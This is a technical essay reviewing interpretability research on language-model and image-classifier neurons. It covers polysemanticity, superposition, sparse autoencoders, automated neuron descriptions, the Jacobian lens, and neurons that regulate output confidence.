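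Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about a known person, Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, "Michael Batkin", and looking at features that were active for at least one of the two. This works if researchers already have an idea of what to compare. If they don't, Ameisen and colleagues suggest finding suppressed features by removing active features one at a time and watching which silent ones turn on.

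## Does a neuron that fires stand for one thing?

Ameisen and colleagues replaced neurons with features because most researchers believed that a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, and one that responds to a single thing is called monosemantic. If a neuron fires only at mentions of Paris, then whenever it is on, we know that Paris came up. If it also fires at semicolons and cooking terms, we can't tell which of the three came up just from seeing that it is on.

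Studies have disagreed about which kind is more common, partly because some researchers started with a concept and looked for a neuron that matched it, while others started with a neuron and tried to describe what it responded to.

### Looking for a neuron that matches a concept

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues compared the filters of image classifiers with pictures in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials and colours. They did this in three steps:

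1. For each filter, find the activation that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the pictures, and mark those positions.
2. For each concept, divide the area that the filter and the concept have in common by the area that either of them covers.
3. Call the filter a detector for its best-matching concept if the result is above 0.04.

Many filters passed, but the threshold was low. Suppose a filter marks 10 units of area, a concept covers 94, and they share 4. The score is the shared area divided by the total area they cover, or 4/100. That is right at the threshold, although 60% of the area where the filter fires most strongly is outside the concept.

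A second test gave better evidence that individual neurons are special. Bau and colleagues mixed the filters' activations into random combinations that kept all the information, and far fewer of these combinations than of the original filters matched a concept. If the network had spread its concepts without regard to individual neurons, the mixing should have made no difference.

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) found the best-known example in text, in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a network of an older design to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its 4,096 neurons tracked whether a review was favourable. That neuron alone sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for all the neurons together. Holding the neuron at a fixed value while the network wrote a review changed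 the review's tone. But all of this text was reviews, so we can't tell what the neuron would do on a recipe or a legal contract.

In 2021, Goh and colleagues found a "Spider-Man neuron" in CLIP that responds to the comic-book hero, to photographs of spiders and to the written word "spider". Whether it stands for one thing or three depends on how closely related the three must be to count as one.

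In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee and colleagues (2023) searched seven language models for over 100 concepts. They trained simple classifiers, called sparse probes, to predict whether a concept was present using only a few neurons, or just one. In the middle layers, they found neurons that seemed dedicated to one property of the text, such as being in French. In the early layers, several neurons responded to a phrase like "social security". Each also responded to unrelated phrases, so only their combination identified it.

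These studies show that some neurons track a concept closely. They are weaker evidence about the typical neuron, because a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons can contain a well-matched neuron for each of 100 concepts even if almost all its other neurons are uninterpretable.

### Starting from the neuron

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, examined individual neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. They were optimistic overall, since they could follow how the network built circles from curves, dog heads from eyes and snouts, and cars from wheels and windows. But some neurons responded to unrelated things. The most famous, 4e:55, responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The researchers also traced a circuit in which a car detector fed into neurons that otherwise seemed to respond to dogs.

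A neuron can also seem to have one meaning because researchers tested it on only one kind of text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues took individual units and, for each one, collected the sentences from several datasets that activated it most strongly. The top sentences within one dataset often shared an obvious pattern, but the pattern changed from one dataset to another. These units were entries in the vector that a layer passes on, rather than neurons in an MLP block. Researchers never ran this test on the sentiment neuron.

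Bills and colleagues (2023) automated the search for meanings in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. They applied three steps to all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL:

1. Show GPT-4 some texts, with the neuron's activation at each token, and ask for a short description of what makes it fire.
2. Give GPT-4 only the description and ask it to guess the activations on other texts.
3. Score the description by how closely the guesses track the real activations.

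Only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%, scored above 0.7 on test texts that included some the neuron responded to strongly. A score of 0.7 means that GPT-4's guesses, based on its description of a neuron, accounted for about half of the variation in that neuron's activations. On randomly chosen text, only 0.2% of neurons scored above 0.7. A low score can mean that a neuron has no simple meaning, but it can also mean that GPT-4 wrote a poor description or guessed badly from a good one.

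In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had a person rate the neurons of a small one-layer language model for interpretability, on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0 because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about what it represented. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Because a person did the rating, the result doesn't depend on GPT-4's abilities. But the model had only 512 neurons, so it had less room for specialised ones than a large model does.

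### Superposition in two dimensions

The leading explanation for these results was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons or dimensions. Suppose a network has two numbers to store three features, A, B and C. It can give each feature its own direction, with the three directions spaced evenly around a circle.

| Active feature | First number | Second number |
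|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer computes B's value by multiplying the two stored numbers by the matching components of B's direction, adding the products and applying ReLU. If only B is active, the result is 1. The same calculation with A's and C's directions gives −0.5 for each, which ReLU turns into 0, so the network recovers all three values exactly from two numbers.

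If A and B are both active, the stored numbers are 0.5 and 0.87. The results for A and B are now only 0.5 each, because each feature's direction partly cancels the other's. Researchers call this interference. The arrangement is useful if the features are rarely active together, because the network can store an extra feature while making only occasional errors.

Someone who studied only the second number would find that it rises with B and falls with C. If B were cat faces and C were fronts of cars, the number would look like a polysemantic unit, and B and C would share it only because their directions happened to fit.

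Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to see when this would happen without anyone arranging it. A network had to squeeze a list of features x into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it:

stored numbers = W·x

reconstruction = ReLU(Wᵀ·(stored numbers) + b)

Training chose the matrix W, whose columns are the features' directions, and the constants b. Some features counted more than others towards the error. With five features and two stored numbers, the result depended on how often each feature was absent:

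| How often each feature is absent | What the network stores |
|---|---|
| Never | the two most important features, each with a dimension to itself |
| 80% of the time | the four most important features, in two opposite pairs |
| 90% of the time | all five, arranged as a pentagon |

In the pentagon, an active feature gives each of its two neighbours a false reading of about 0.31, which a negative constant in b can remove. Higher-dimensional spaces have room for many more nearly perpendicular directions, so a large network could in principle store far more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues also found that small networks could do some computations in superposition, but thought it very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks.

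A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. A network may have enough neurons for its features but not line the features up with individual neurons. Suppose one feature raises both of two neurons by 1, while another raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1. Each neuron responds to both features, but the features don't interfere with each other. A later layer can recover the first feature by adding the two activations, and the second by subtracting the second neuron's activation from the first's.

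### Why researchers turned to sparse autoencoders

Under both explanations, the meaningful units are directions that combine many neurons, and someone has to find those directions before explaining anything. A sparse autoencoder is a second model that researchers train to do this. It has a long list of directions, usually many more than there are neurons, and it rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few of them:

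1. Calculate a strength for every direction from the activations, and use ReLU to set negative strengths to zero.
2. Multiply each direction by its strength and add up the results.
3. Adjust the directions and the calculation to make the sum closer to the original activations, with a penalty on the total of the strengths.

The example with three features shows why the penalty is needed. If the stored numbers are −0.5 and 0.87, a strength of 1 for B reproduces them. But the three directions add up to zero, so strengths of 2 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C reproduce them just as well. The penalty pushes the autoencoder toward the first answer because its strengths total 1 instead of 7.

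In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, the median interpretability rating was 12 out of 14 for features from a sparse autoencoder and 0 for neurons. This contrast was a major reason researchers chose to study features instead of neurons. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) still describes each neuron's activation as contributing to several features in a way that depends on context.

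Sparse autoencoders reconstruct a model's vectors imperfectly, and the error can be large. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that replacing one layer's vectors in a language model with the autoencoder's version usually made the model's predictions about as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. To study a whole circuit, researchers would need to replace vectors at several layers. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, broadly agreed but guessed that autoencoders could still be useful, and said that researchers didn't know how to evaluate their quality.

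Neurons don't have this problem, because they are already part of the model. If most of them were readable, we would have less reason to accept the losses.

### The cat-and-car neuron again

In October 2026, Cammarata argued that the famous examples of polysemantic neurons had been misread. This was partly self-criticism, since Cammarata had co-written *Zoom In* and started the OpenAI project that produced the 1.7% figure.

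The Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网) reports in *推翻一切！* ("Overturning Everything!", 2026) that Cammarata now thinks neuron 4e:55 detects V shapes. Its positive pole responds to the pointed face of a fox, a jet of flame, the front of a car and the spray from a fireboat. Its negative pole responds to round things such as balls and wheels.

Researchers made the original mistake because they relied on images that a computer had adjusted to make the neuron fire as strongly as possible. The training pictures contained many cats and dogs, so the adjustments tended to add whiskers and fur even if the neuron was responding to the outline. Cammarata's team changed the procedure to match more closely how real pictures activate the neuron. They also looked at what lowered its activation, which older studies had mostly ignored.

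The V-shape description makes two predictions that "cats and cars" doesn't. The neuron should fire at V-shaped things that are neither cats nor cars, and it should respond less to a cat or car whose outline has no V. The fireboat fits the first prediction. But even with this description, when 4e:55 is on we still don't know whether the picture shows a cat or a car, only that the network has detected a V.

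Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that seemed to store a car feature among dog neurons. Superposition would require some later neuron to recover the car feature from that combination, and Cammarata found none that did. Leiphone reports that the supposed dog neurons respond to symmetrical objects facing the camera and pass that information to both the car circuit and the dog circuit. If so, a car viewed from the front would activate them because it is symmetrical, without any superposition. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit with the structure that superposition predicts.

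Other neurons in InceptionV1 are hard to interpret because, according to Cammarata, its architecture overloaded the last layers. Almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret in the original network, but 99 to 100% were after later improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data.

### Offshoots

Many neurons in language models respond to things that don't seem to belong together. Cammarata attributes most of these cases to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's range grows during training as new triggers develop from earlier ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated triggers.

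If a neuron's triggers come from recursive generalization, a chain of related steps should connect them. Under superposition they can be unrelated, because a neuron can combine any features that seldom interfere with each other.

A chain is easy to find after the fact, though. In an example that Leiphone retells, a neuron first responds to rapeseed flowers, then to yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli. With steps that loose, someone could connect almost any two objects. Watching a neuron during training gives better evidence, since the intermediate steps should appear in order. Cammarata has watched neurons develop and says the pattern holds everywhere so far. A blind test would also help. Researchers could ask people to connect a set of triggers from one neuron and a set drawn at random from different neurons, without telling them which set was which.

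Even if recursive generalization is right, the neuron's "on" state is no less ambiguous. A person reading a list of active neurons would still have to work out whether this one fired at "iy" or at "do it yourself". But the triggers would be related, which makes them easier to find and describe than arbitrary ones.

According to Leiphone, Cammarata also cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch to see what it would do with far fewer neurons. One neuron responded to curves and rings, replacing ten separate detectors for curves at different angles, and two responded to circular shapes. None of the ten mixed unrelated shapes. Cammarata saw a similar pattern across a 300-fold range of model sizes, with one neuron responding to many kinds of car in smaller models and separate neurons responding to specific kinds in larger ones.

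That experiment may be a weak test of superposition. In the toy networks, superposition appeared only when features were usually absent. Curves and circles are common in photographs, so superposition would cause constant interference, and it probably wouldn't appear in the toy networks under those conditions either. Squeezing a layer that detects rare things would be a stronger test.

### What the 90% counts

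Cammarata's main evidence for language models is a set of preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. The audits suggest that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata says that models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, give similar results.

The 1.7% figure from 2023 came from GPT-2 XL and required a description to predict a neuron's activations numerically. The 90% figure from 2026 came from a newer model, Qwen3-32B, with better tools, and required a neuron to have an identifiable job. Because the model, tools and test all changed, the increase doesn't measure how much more readable models have become. Researchers could separate these changes by applying the new audit to GPT-2 XL, or the old score to Qwen3-32B.

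If 90% of poles have one main job, and the two poles of a neuron are independent, then only 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole. Even those neurons could do two different things, one at each pole, as 4e:55 does with V shapes and round shapes. To interpret such a neuron, we need to know the sign of its activation as well as its size.

Cammarata acknowledges how much the number depends on judgement. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. Whether that neuron stands for one thing depends on the threshold and on whether we count his associates as part of the same subject. The number also depends on whether we count similar idioms in two languages as one thing or two.

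When Cammarata looked only at strong activations and counted every pole that was not an arbitrary mixture, the figure rose to about 97%, based on small samples. A pole with two related jobs would pass this test but fail the "one main job" test.

The tools can also make a neuron's activations seem less related than they are. The neuron that responds to the *Titanic* also seemed to respond to several unrelated things, but many of those activations occurred where "boat" was about to come next. The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text. Cammarata regards any single score as a rough guide and thinks it is more important to understand why several things share a neuron. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

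### Grouping by circuit

Tigges and colleagues tried to rely less on judgement by examining what a neuron does in a calculation, rather than whether the texts that activate it look alike. For a given firing in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons used the result. They then grouped firings with similar connections into what they call modes.

Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. Others had several, but few enough to list and describe. One neuron, for example, responds to Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, meaning they stand for more than one thing.

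Grouping by circuit answers a slightly different question from the one Olah and colleagues asked. Two texts that look unrelated can activate a neuron through the same connections, and grouping by circuit counts them as one mode. That may be the right way to count for someone who wants to know how the model works, but someone who sees only that the neuron was on still can't tell which of the two texts activated it.

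A neuron that occasionally fires for a second topic can also mislead more than that topic's small share of firings suggests. Suppose 98% of the Colorado neuron's strong firings concern Colorado and 2% concern tornadoes. The label "Colorado" is then very accurate on average, but it is wrong every time the neuron fires on text about a tornado in Kansas.

A method called ROTATE uses the model's weights, instead of example texts, to split a single neuron into several channels, each associated with its own group of words. If a neuron has several channels, a single label may leave some of them out. But the channels still belong to that neuron, so researchers can describe it more fully without replacing it with features spread over many neurons.

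Tigges and colleagues studied neurons inside experts. Some researchers have found that such neurons are less polysemantic than neurons in dense models, which would make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B an easier case than a dense model. But Cammarata found the two kinds of model roughly similar. Part of any difference could also come from how the router sorts tokens, as in inneratom-ai's k-means check.

### Predicting firings from a description

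If a short description captures what a neuron does, someone with only that description should be able to predict when the neuron fires. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on each neuron and write a description of it, then tested the descriptions in three ways.

In the first test, a model read the description and judged whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This comparison is easy because random text is seldom related to the description. For example, a passage about Colorado is easier to tell from a cake recipe than from a passage about Utah.

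The accuracy also doesn't show how often a predicted firing is real. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in 1% of passages, and the model is right 95% of the time both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't. Out of 10,000 passages, the model would pick out 95 of the 100 where the neuron fires, but also 495 of the other 9,900. Only about 16% of its predicted firings would be real.

In the second test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's activation at each token. Tigges and colleagues removed the neuron, which made the language model's predictions worse, and put the simulated activations in its place. In the neuron's high-activation range, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. For example, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.1 and the best possible repair would undo 0.08 of this, a score of 73% would mean that the simulated activations undid about 0.058.

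Oikarinen and Weng's explanations scored only 0.07 in a similar test, but that test included weak activations and used an image classifier.

In the third test, agents used the descriptions to write new text that made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify something the neurons respond to, but it doesn't rule out other triggers. If a neuron fires on both Colorado and tornadoes, a description that mentions only Colorado could still lead to a record activation.

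### Which texts to test on

Bolukbasi and colleagues' warning applies to all three tests, because a description can fit one collection of text and fail on another. testingthewaters praised Goodfire's work but asked what text it had used, and proposed several kinds that would be harder:

- patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself
- nonsense made of random words
- unusual tokens known to make models behave strangely
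- system prompts and other documents that developers emphasise in training
- attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules

A neuron that responds to Colorado in news articles and encyclopedias might respond to something quite different in a jailbreak prompt. testingthewaters also suggests judging an explanation by whether we learn more about the model's behaviour from it than we could from reading the prompt.

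Testing what makes a neuron fire doesn't show what it does when it fires. Shone and Dunlap studied these effects and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

### Superposition outside the neurons

Some of the evidence for superposition may be right about language models but wrong about their neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a well-trained model without spare capacity probably uses something like superposition in the residual stream, but not in its MLP neurons. (A model with plenty of spare room would have no need for it anywhere.)

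Part of the argument is that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. In Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, each token's vector has 4,096 entries, which have to carry information to and from 458,752 neurons (32 layers of 14,336), or 112 neurons per entry. Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, their output vectors could not all be at right angles to each other.

Linsefors also thinks that superposition in both places would cause too much interference. In a space with 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.03. If 100 other features are active at a strength of 1, their overlaps add up to a typical error of about 0.3 in reading any one feature. A neuron that detects one feature can filter out an error of that size if its threshold is high enough. If the neurons themselves mixed many features, they would add further errors for later layers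 to handle. A network could use some of its capacity to correct them, but Linsefors thinks it would probably lose more than it gained.

Elhage and colleagues' toy networks fit this division fairly well. In their basic experiment, the network applies no activation function to the compressed numbers, so they resemble the residual stream. It applies ReLU only when it reconstructs the features.

Evidence that networks can compute more functions than they have neurons has also weakened. One small network seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found that its unexpectedly good performance came from a noisy residual stream that mixed the inputs. The advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing. This removes one example of computation in superposition but doesn't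 rule it out in large models.

Linsefors's last piece of evidence comes from VPD, a Goodfire method that breaks a model's weights into simpler components. It yielded fewer active components in the MLP blocks than there were neurons. If neurons were performing many separate calculations in superposition, we might expect more components than neurons. VPD could undercount, though, by missing rare components or combining several into one.

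Even if each neuron has one general meaning, a model may store more facts than it has neurons, because it could use a different group of neurons for each fact. Thirty neurons, for example, can form 4,060 different groups of three. Seeing that one neuron in a group was on would tell us something about the subject, but we would need to see the rest of the group to know which fact the model was using.

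## Does what turns a neuron on reveal what it does to the output?

Most of the descriptions so far cover what makes a neuron fire. Knowing this would be a poor guide to the output of the small network from the first section. On the input (2, 1.5), h2 fires more strongly than the other two neurons but adds only 0.15 to a score of 2.15. A neuron therefore needs both an input-side description of the inputs that turn it on and an output-side description of the change its output vector makes.

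Neuroscientists make the same distinction. A cell's receptive field is what it responds to, and its projective field is its effect on the cells that come after it. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) borrow both terms in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* and point out that most interpretability methods analyze activations, which reflect only the receptive field.

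### Describing the inputs

The usual way to write an input-side description of a neuron is to collect the texts that activate it most strongly and ask what they have in common. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research organisation Transluce did this for every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adapting the method that Bills and colleagues had used on GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, they separately described the texts with the highest activations and the texts with the most negative activations. They generated 25 descriptions for each set and kept the one that best predicted the neuron's activations.

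One neuron's activations are highest on phrases like "the east coast" and most negative on places in the Pacific Northwest. The descriptions predicted activations slightly better than descriptions written by people did.

Descriptions were again compared mostly on texts that activated the neuron strongly, with 20 texts from the top of its activation range and 5 chosen at random. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron can have a large effect on an output even when its activation is below the range their descriptions cover.

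Descriptions like these can also miss the word that a neuron helps to predict, as happened with the *Titanic* neuron and "boat". The neuron that adds "John" for both John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel is in layer 28 of the same Llama model. Shone and Dunlap found that its description in Choi and colleagues' collection didn't include "John".

### What a label can say about a decision

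Even a perfect description of what turns a neuron on leaves out what the neuron does to the output. In *Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis on Labeled Text Data*, Das, Dalal and Hitzler (2025) labelled the 64 ReLU neurons in the last hidden layer of a network that sorts AG-News stories into four topics. For each neuron, they compared stories that brought it to at least 80% of its maximum activation with stories that left it at 20% or less, and turned the words typical of the first group into a label such as "software, code, internet".

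To test the labels, Das and colleagues had GPT-4 write sentences with and without the labelled concepts. A label passed if at least 8 out of 10 sentences with the concept brought the neuron above its 80% threshold. They could test the labels of 53 neurons. Of these labels, 31 passed, and 25 passed again on a second set of sentences. For 23 of the 25, activations were significantly higher on sentences with the concept than without it.

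Das and colleagues conclude that concepts activate the neurons, "which in turn influence the network's output". Their tests support only the first half, because they report no measurement of the neurons' effect on the output. Seven of the 25 neurons had labels made up of the same three terms: Iraq, Baghdad and the Gaza Strip. Some of these neurons might push strongly towards "world affairs", some might push away from "sports", and some might have as little influence as h2. Das and colleagues could easily check this by multiplying each neuron's activation by its weight for each of the four classes, since the neurons are in the last hidden layer.

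A neuron can also be given a label despite many false alarms. One neuron labelled "company, institution" passed although it was also on for 4 of the 10 sentences without the concept. Its being on is therefore not reliable evidence that the story mentioned a company, let alone that this mention determined the answer.

### Reading the output vector

Vocabulary projection is the simplest way to describe what a neuron does to the output. It uses the calculation that gives a neuron's direct share of a logit. We take the dot product of the neuron's output vector with the vector of every token in the vocabulary, then list the tokens with the highest and lowest results. This needs only the model's weights, not example texts.

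A negative activation reverses a neuron's effect on the tokens in its list. The "John" neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so the neuron promotes the tokens at the bottom of its list.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) found that output-side descriptions can substantially improve on descriptions based only on activating texts. But they can express only what the model's vocabulary has tokens for, so a neuron that helps close brackets might have a clear list of tokens, while one that makes a text more formal might not.

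Vocabulary projection is also less reliable in layers further from the output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that each layer can store a concept along whatever direction suits the next steps of the calculation, and that only the last layers have to match the token vectors. An early neuron's vector might therefore match the token vector for "dog" by coincidence, while later layers treat it as something else.

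### The J-lens

A newer method takes account of what later layers do. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). A Jacobian is a table showing how much each entry in one vector changes if we slightly change each entry in another. For each layer, the J-lens uses an average:

J = average of (change in the final vector / change in this layer's vector)

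The average covers every token in 1,000 prompts, and for each token it includes the effect on that token and all later ones. To interpret a neuron, we multiply J by the neuron's output vector and compare the result with the token vectors, as in vocabulary projection.

Suppose a model's vectors have only two entries, and the vectors for "dog" and "cat" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). An early neuron has the output vector (1, 0), so vocabulary projection gives "dog". But if later layers usually erase the first entry and add its value to the second, J turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), and the J-lens gives "cat". After the last layer, no later layers remain to change the vector, so the two methods agree.

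Because the average includes later tokens, the J-lens can also pick up concepts that the model isn't about to write. When Anthropic's researchers applied it to the residual stream of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model was counting to five, it found "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Its results were noisy and mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. The basic version also covers only concepts that fit into a single token, a limit that *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses.

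More subtly, averaging can hide a neuron's effects. If a neuron's output vector raises the logit for "cat" by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, the average is 0. The J-lens then shows no effect on "cat", even though the neuron changes that logit in every context.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) analyse this in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*. They show that the strength with which a direction appears in the J-lens is a product of three numbers:

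strength = average size of effect × consistency across later tokens × consistency across contexts

Both kinds of consistency range from 0 to 1. A neuron whose effect has an average size of 1, with consistencies of 0.9 and 0.2, would have a strength of 0.18 in the lens. A neuron with an average effect of 0.4 and consistencies of 0.9 and 0.9 would have a strength of about 0.32, so it would rank higher even though its effect is less than half as large. A neuron that tracks a document's topic is likely to score well on both kinds of consistency, while one whose effect depends on an instruction such as "today is opposite day" is unlikely to.

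In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reduce another source of error, the very noisy Jacobians that some tokens give, which spoil the average. Their J++ lens groups similar activations, calculates a Jacobian for each group and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the groups that give poor readings. It found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens. But it uses one matrix per layer for all contexts, so effects that differ between contexts can still cancel out.

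### Unrelated inputs, one output

Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to revisit three reasons why researchers had given up on neurons: single neurons fire on unrelated inputs, the same concept seems to take a different form in different layers, and facts seem to involve many neurons at once. They looked at both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the output, and tested their ideas by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

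The "John" neuron illustrates their answer to the first objection. It activates on both a password-cracking program and a Gospel, which are unrelated, so it looks polysemantic from its inputs. But its only effect on the output is to add "John". In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

Even with that figure, "on" is still ambiguous. The "John" neuron adds the same vector in both contexts, apart from its length, so other neurons or attention must distinguish the hacker's tool from the evangelist. It is also debatable whether a shared name counts as one concept, since the two Johns have only the word in common.

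A rate of 1% per case can still affect long explanations. If an explanation lists 300 neurons that were on, up to three of them, on average, would be adding two unrelated concepts. The rate may also depend on the J-lens, because its averaging could hide a second meaning of a neuron's vector that matters only in certain contexts.

To test the second objection, that each layer uses its own code, Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. If each layer had its own code, a vector that meant "John" in one layer should have meant something else in another. The result is plausible because whatever a neuron in a transformer adds to the residual stream stays there until something cancels it. If layers 11 to 20 all use what a neuron in layer 10 added, it helps if that vector means the same thing in each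 of them.

This seems to conflict with the J-lens, which exists because representations change between layers. Both can be true if the changes are mostly near the start and end of the model, since the earlier claim covers only "most layers". Anthropic's researchers found that J-lens readings become coherent only after an initial band of layers, and that in the final few layers they switch from abstract concepts to the next token.

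On the third objection, Shone and Dunlap agree that facts are distributed. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. But those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so a person could still follow how the model recalled it, even though the recall often took several paths.

"Related" is a fairly loose standard, though. Neurons for France, cities and governments would all count as related to the fact that Paris is the capital of France, but they would probably also be on if the model wrongly answered "Lyon". To explain the right answer, we would need to know which of these neurons favoured "Paris" over "Lyon", and by how much.

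### Comparing input and output weights

The "John" neuron shows that inputs and output can differ, but not how often they do. Gerstner and Schütze studied this using only the weights of 12 language models with gated neurons. For every neuron, they used cosine similarity to compare the direction of its output vector with those of its gate weights and its second-input weights. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. They called two directions related if the similarity was above 0.5 or below −0.5, and sorted the neurons into six classes.

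The last column of the table uses their example of a neuron that detects that "review" is a likely next word. Where an example includes a condition, the condition is that the model expects a verb.

| Class | Output vector and second-input weights | Output vector and gate weights | Typical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | same direction | related | promotes "review" further |
| Conditional enrichment | same direction | unrelated | promotes "review" further if a verb is expected |
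| Depletion | opposite | related | makes "review" less likely |
| Conditional depletion | opposite | unrelated | makes "review" less likely if a verb is expected |
| Proportional change | unrelated | related | promotes "review" if a verb is expected, and otherwise makes it less likely |
| Orthogonal output | unrelated | unrelated | adds something different from what it detected |

A description of what activates a depletion neuron can be accurate and still suggest the wrong effect on the output. The texts that activate it most strongly might all lead up to the word "review", for example. Someone who labelled it a "review neuron" would probably expect it to promote that word, but it suppresses it.

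In Llama-3.2-3B, about 75% of neurons were in the "orthogonal output" class, meaning that the direction that turns them on is not close to the direction they add. Most of the rest were conditional enrichment neurons, which made up a large share of the early-middle layers. In all 12 models, neurons in the early-middle layers tended to add more of what they detected, while those in the last few layers tended to reduce it.

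Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the earlier neurons add related information, such as "Dublin" after "Ireland", and that the later ones remove information the model doesn't need to predict the next token. They had not yet tested this by switching neurons off. The pattern may be specific to gated neurons, because an earlier study of GPT-2, which uses GELU without gating, found depletion neurons mostly in earlier layers.

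The 75% probably overstates how often inputs and outputs are unrelated in meaning. Random directions in such a large space hardly overlap, so a similarity of 0.3 would be far more than chance would produce, but it would count as unrelated here. Two vectors at right angles can also stand for closely connected ideas. For example, one neuron in OLMo-7B belongs to the orthogonal class even though it fires most strongly on "here or" and promotes "there".

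Many of another OLMo neuron's strongest negative activations are on "at" where "once" should come next. These activations promote "when", although the texts suggest an "at once" neuron. Gerstner and Schütze found a web page containing "at when", apparently because a program had paraphrased a text and replaced "once" with a supposed synonym. They suspect that the model had learned from such pages. Neither the activating texts nor the promoted word would have been enough to work this out.

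The classification covers every neuron, but the examples may not be typical. They were chosen because they were expected to be interpretable, and all of them come from the last few layers.

### Neurons that change confidence

Some neurons have a large effect that vocabulary projection doesn't show. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how one such group works. These neurons sit in the last layer and have unusually long output vectors, but they change every token's logit by almost the same amount. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so these neurons seemed to do nothing.

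These neurons affect the output through the step that rescales the residual stream to a standard size just before the model calculates the logits. Suppose the residual stream vector has a length of 10, and one of these neurons adds a vector of length 17 at right angles to it. The total length is now about 20, so rescaling leaves the original vector at half the size it would otherwise have. If the logits for three tokens would have been 3, 1 and 0, they become 1.5, 0.5 and 0.

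| Token | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 63% |
| B | 11% | 23% |
| C | 4% | 14% |

Some neurons make the model less certain about the next token without changing the order in which it ranks the options. Stolfo and colleagues call these entropy neurons, after a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. An entropy neuron rarely changes the text if a program always picks the most probable token, but it makes unlikely words more common if the program draws tokens at random.

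To check the explanation, the researchers replaced a neuron's activation in GPT-2 Small with its average and measured how much the loss changed, then repeated the test with the rescaling held fixed. The two results hardly differed for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For six entropy neurons, the effect was much smaller with the rescaling fixed, and sometimes mostly disappeared. GPT-2 Small's residual stream has about a dozen directions that barely affect any logit, and the entropy neurons' output vectors lie almost entirely along them. The researchers found similar neurons in other models with up to 7 billion parameters.

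Lower confidence can be useful. In the example, the neuron raises the loss by 0.29 if A is the right token, but lowers it by 1.21 if C is right. Stolfo and colleagues found that entropy neurons reduce confidence when a model is continuing a repeated passage, which limits the loss if the repetition breaks off.

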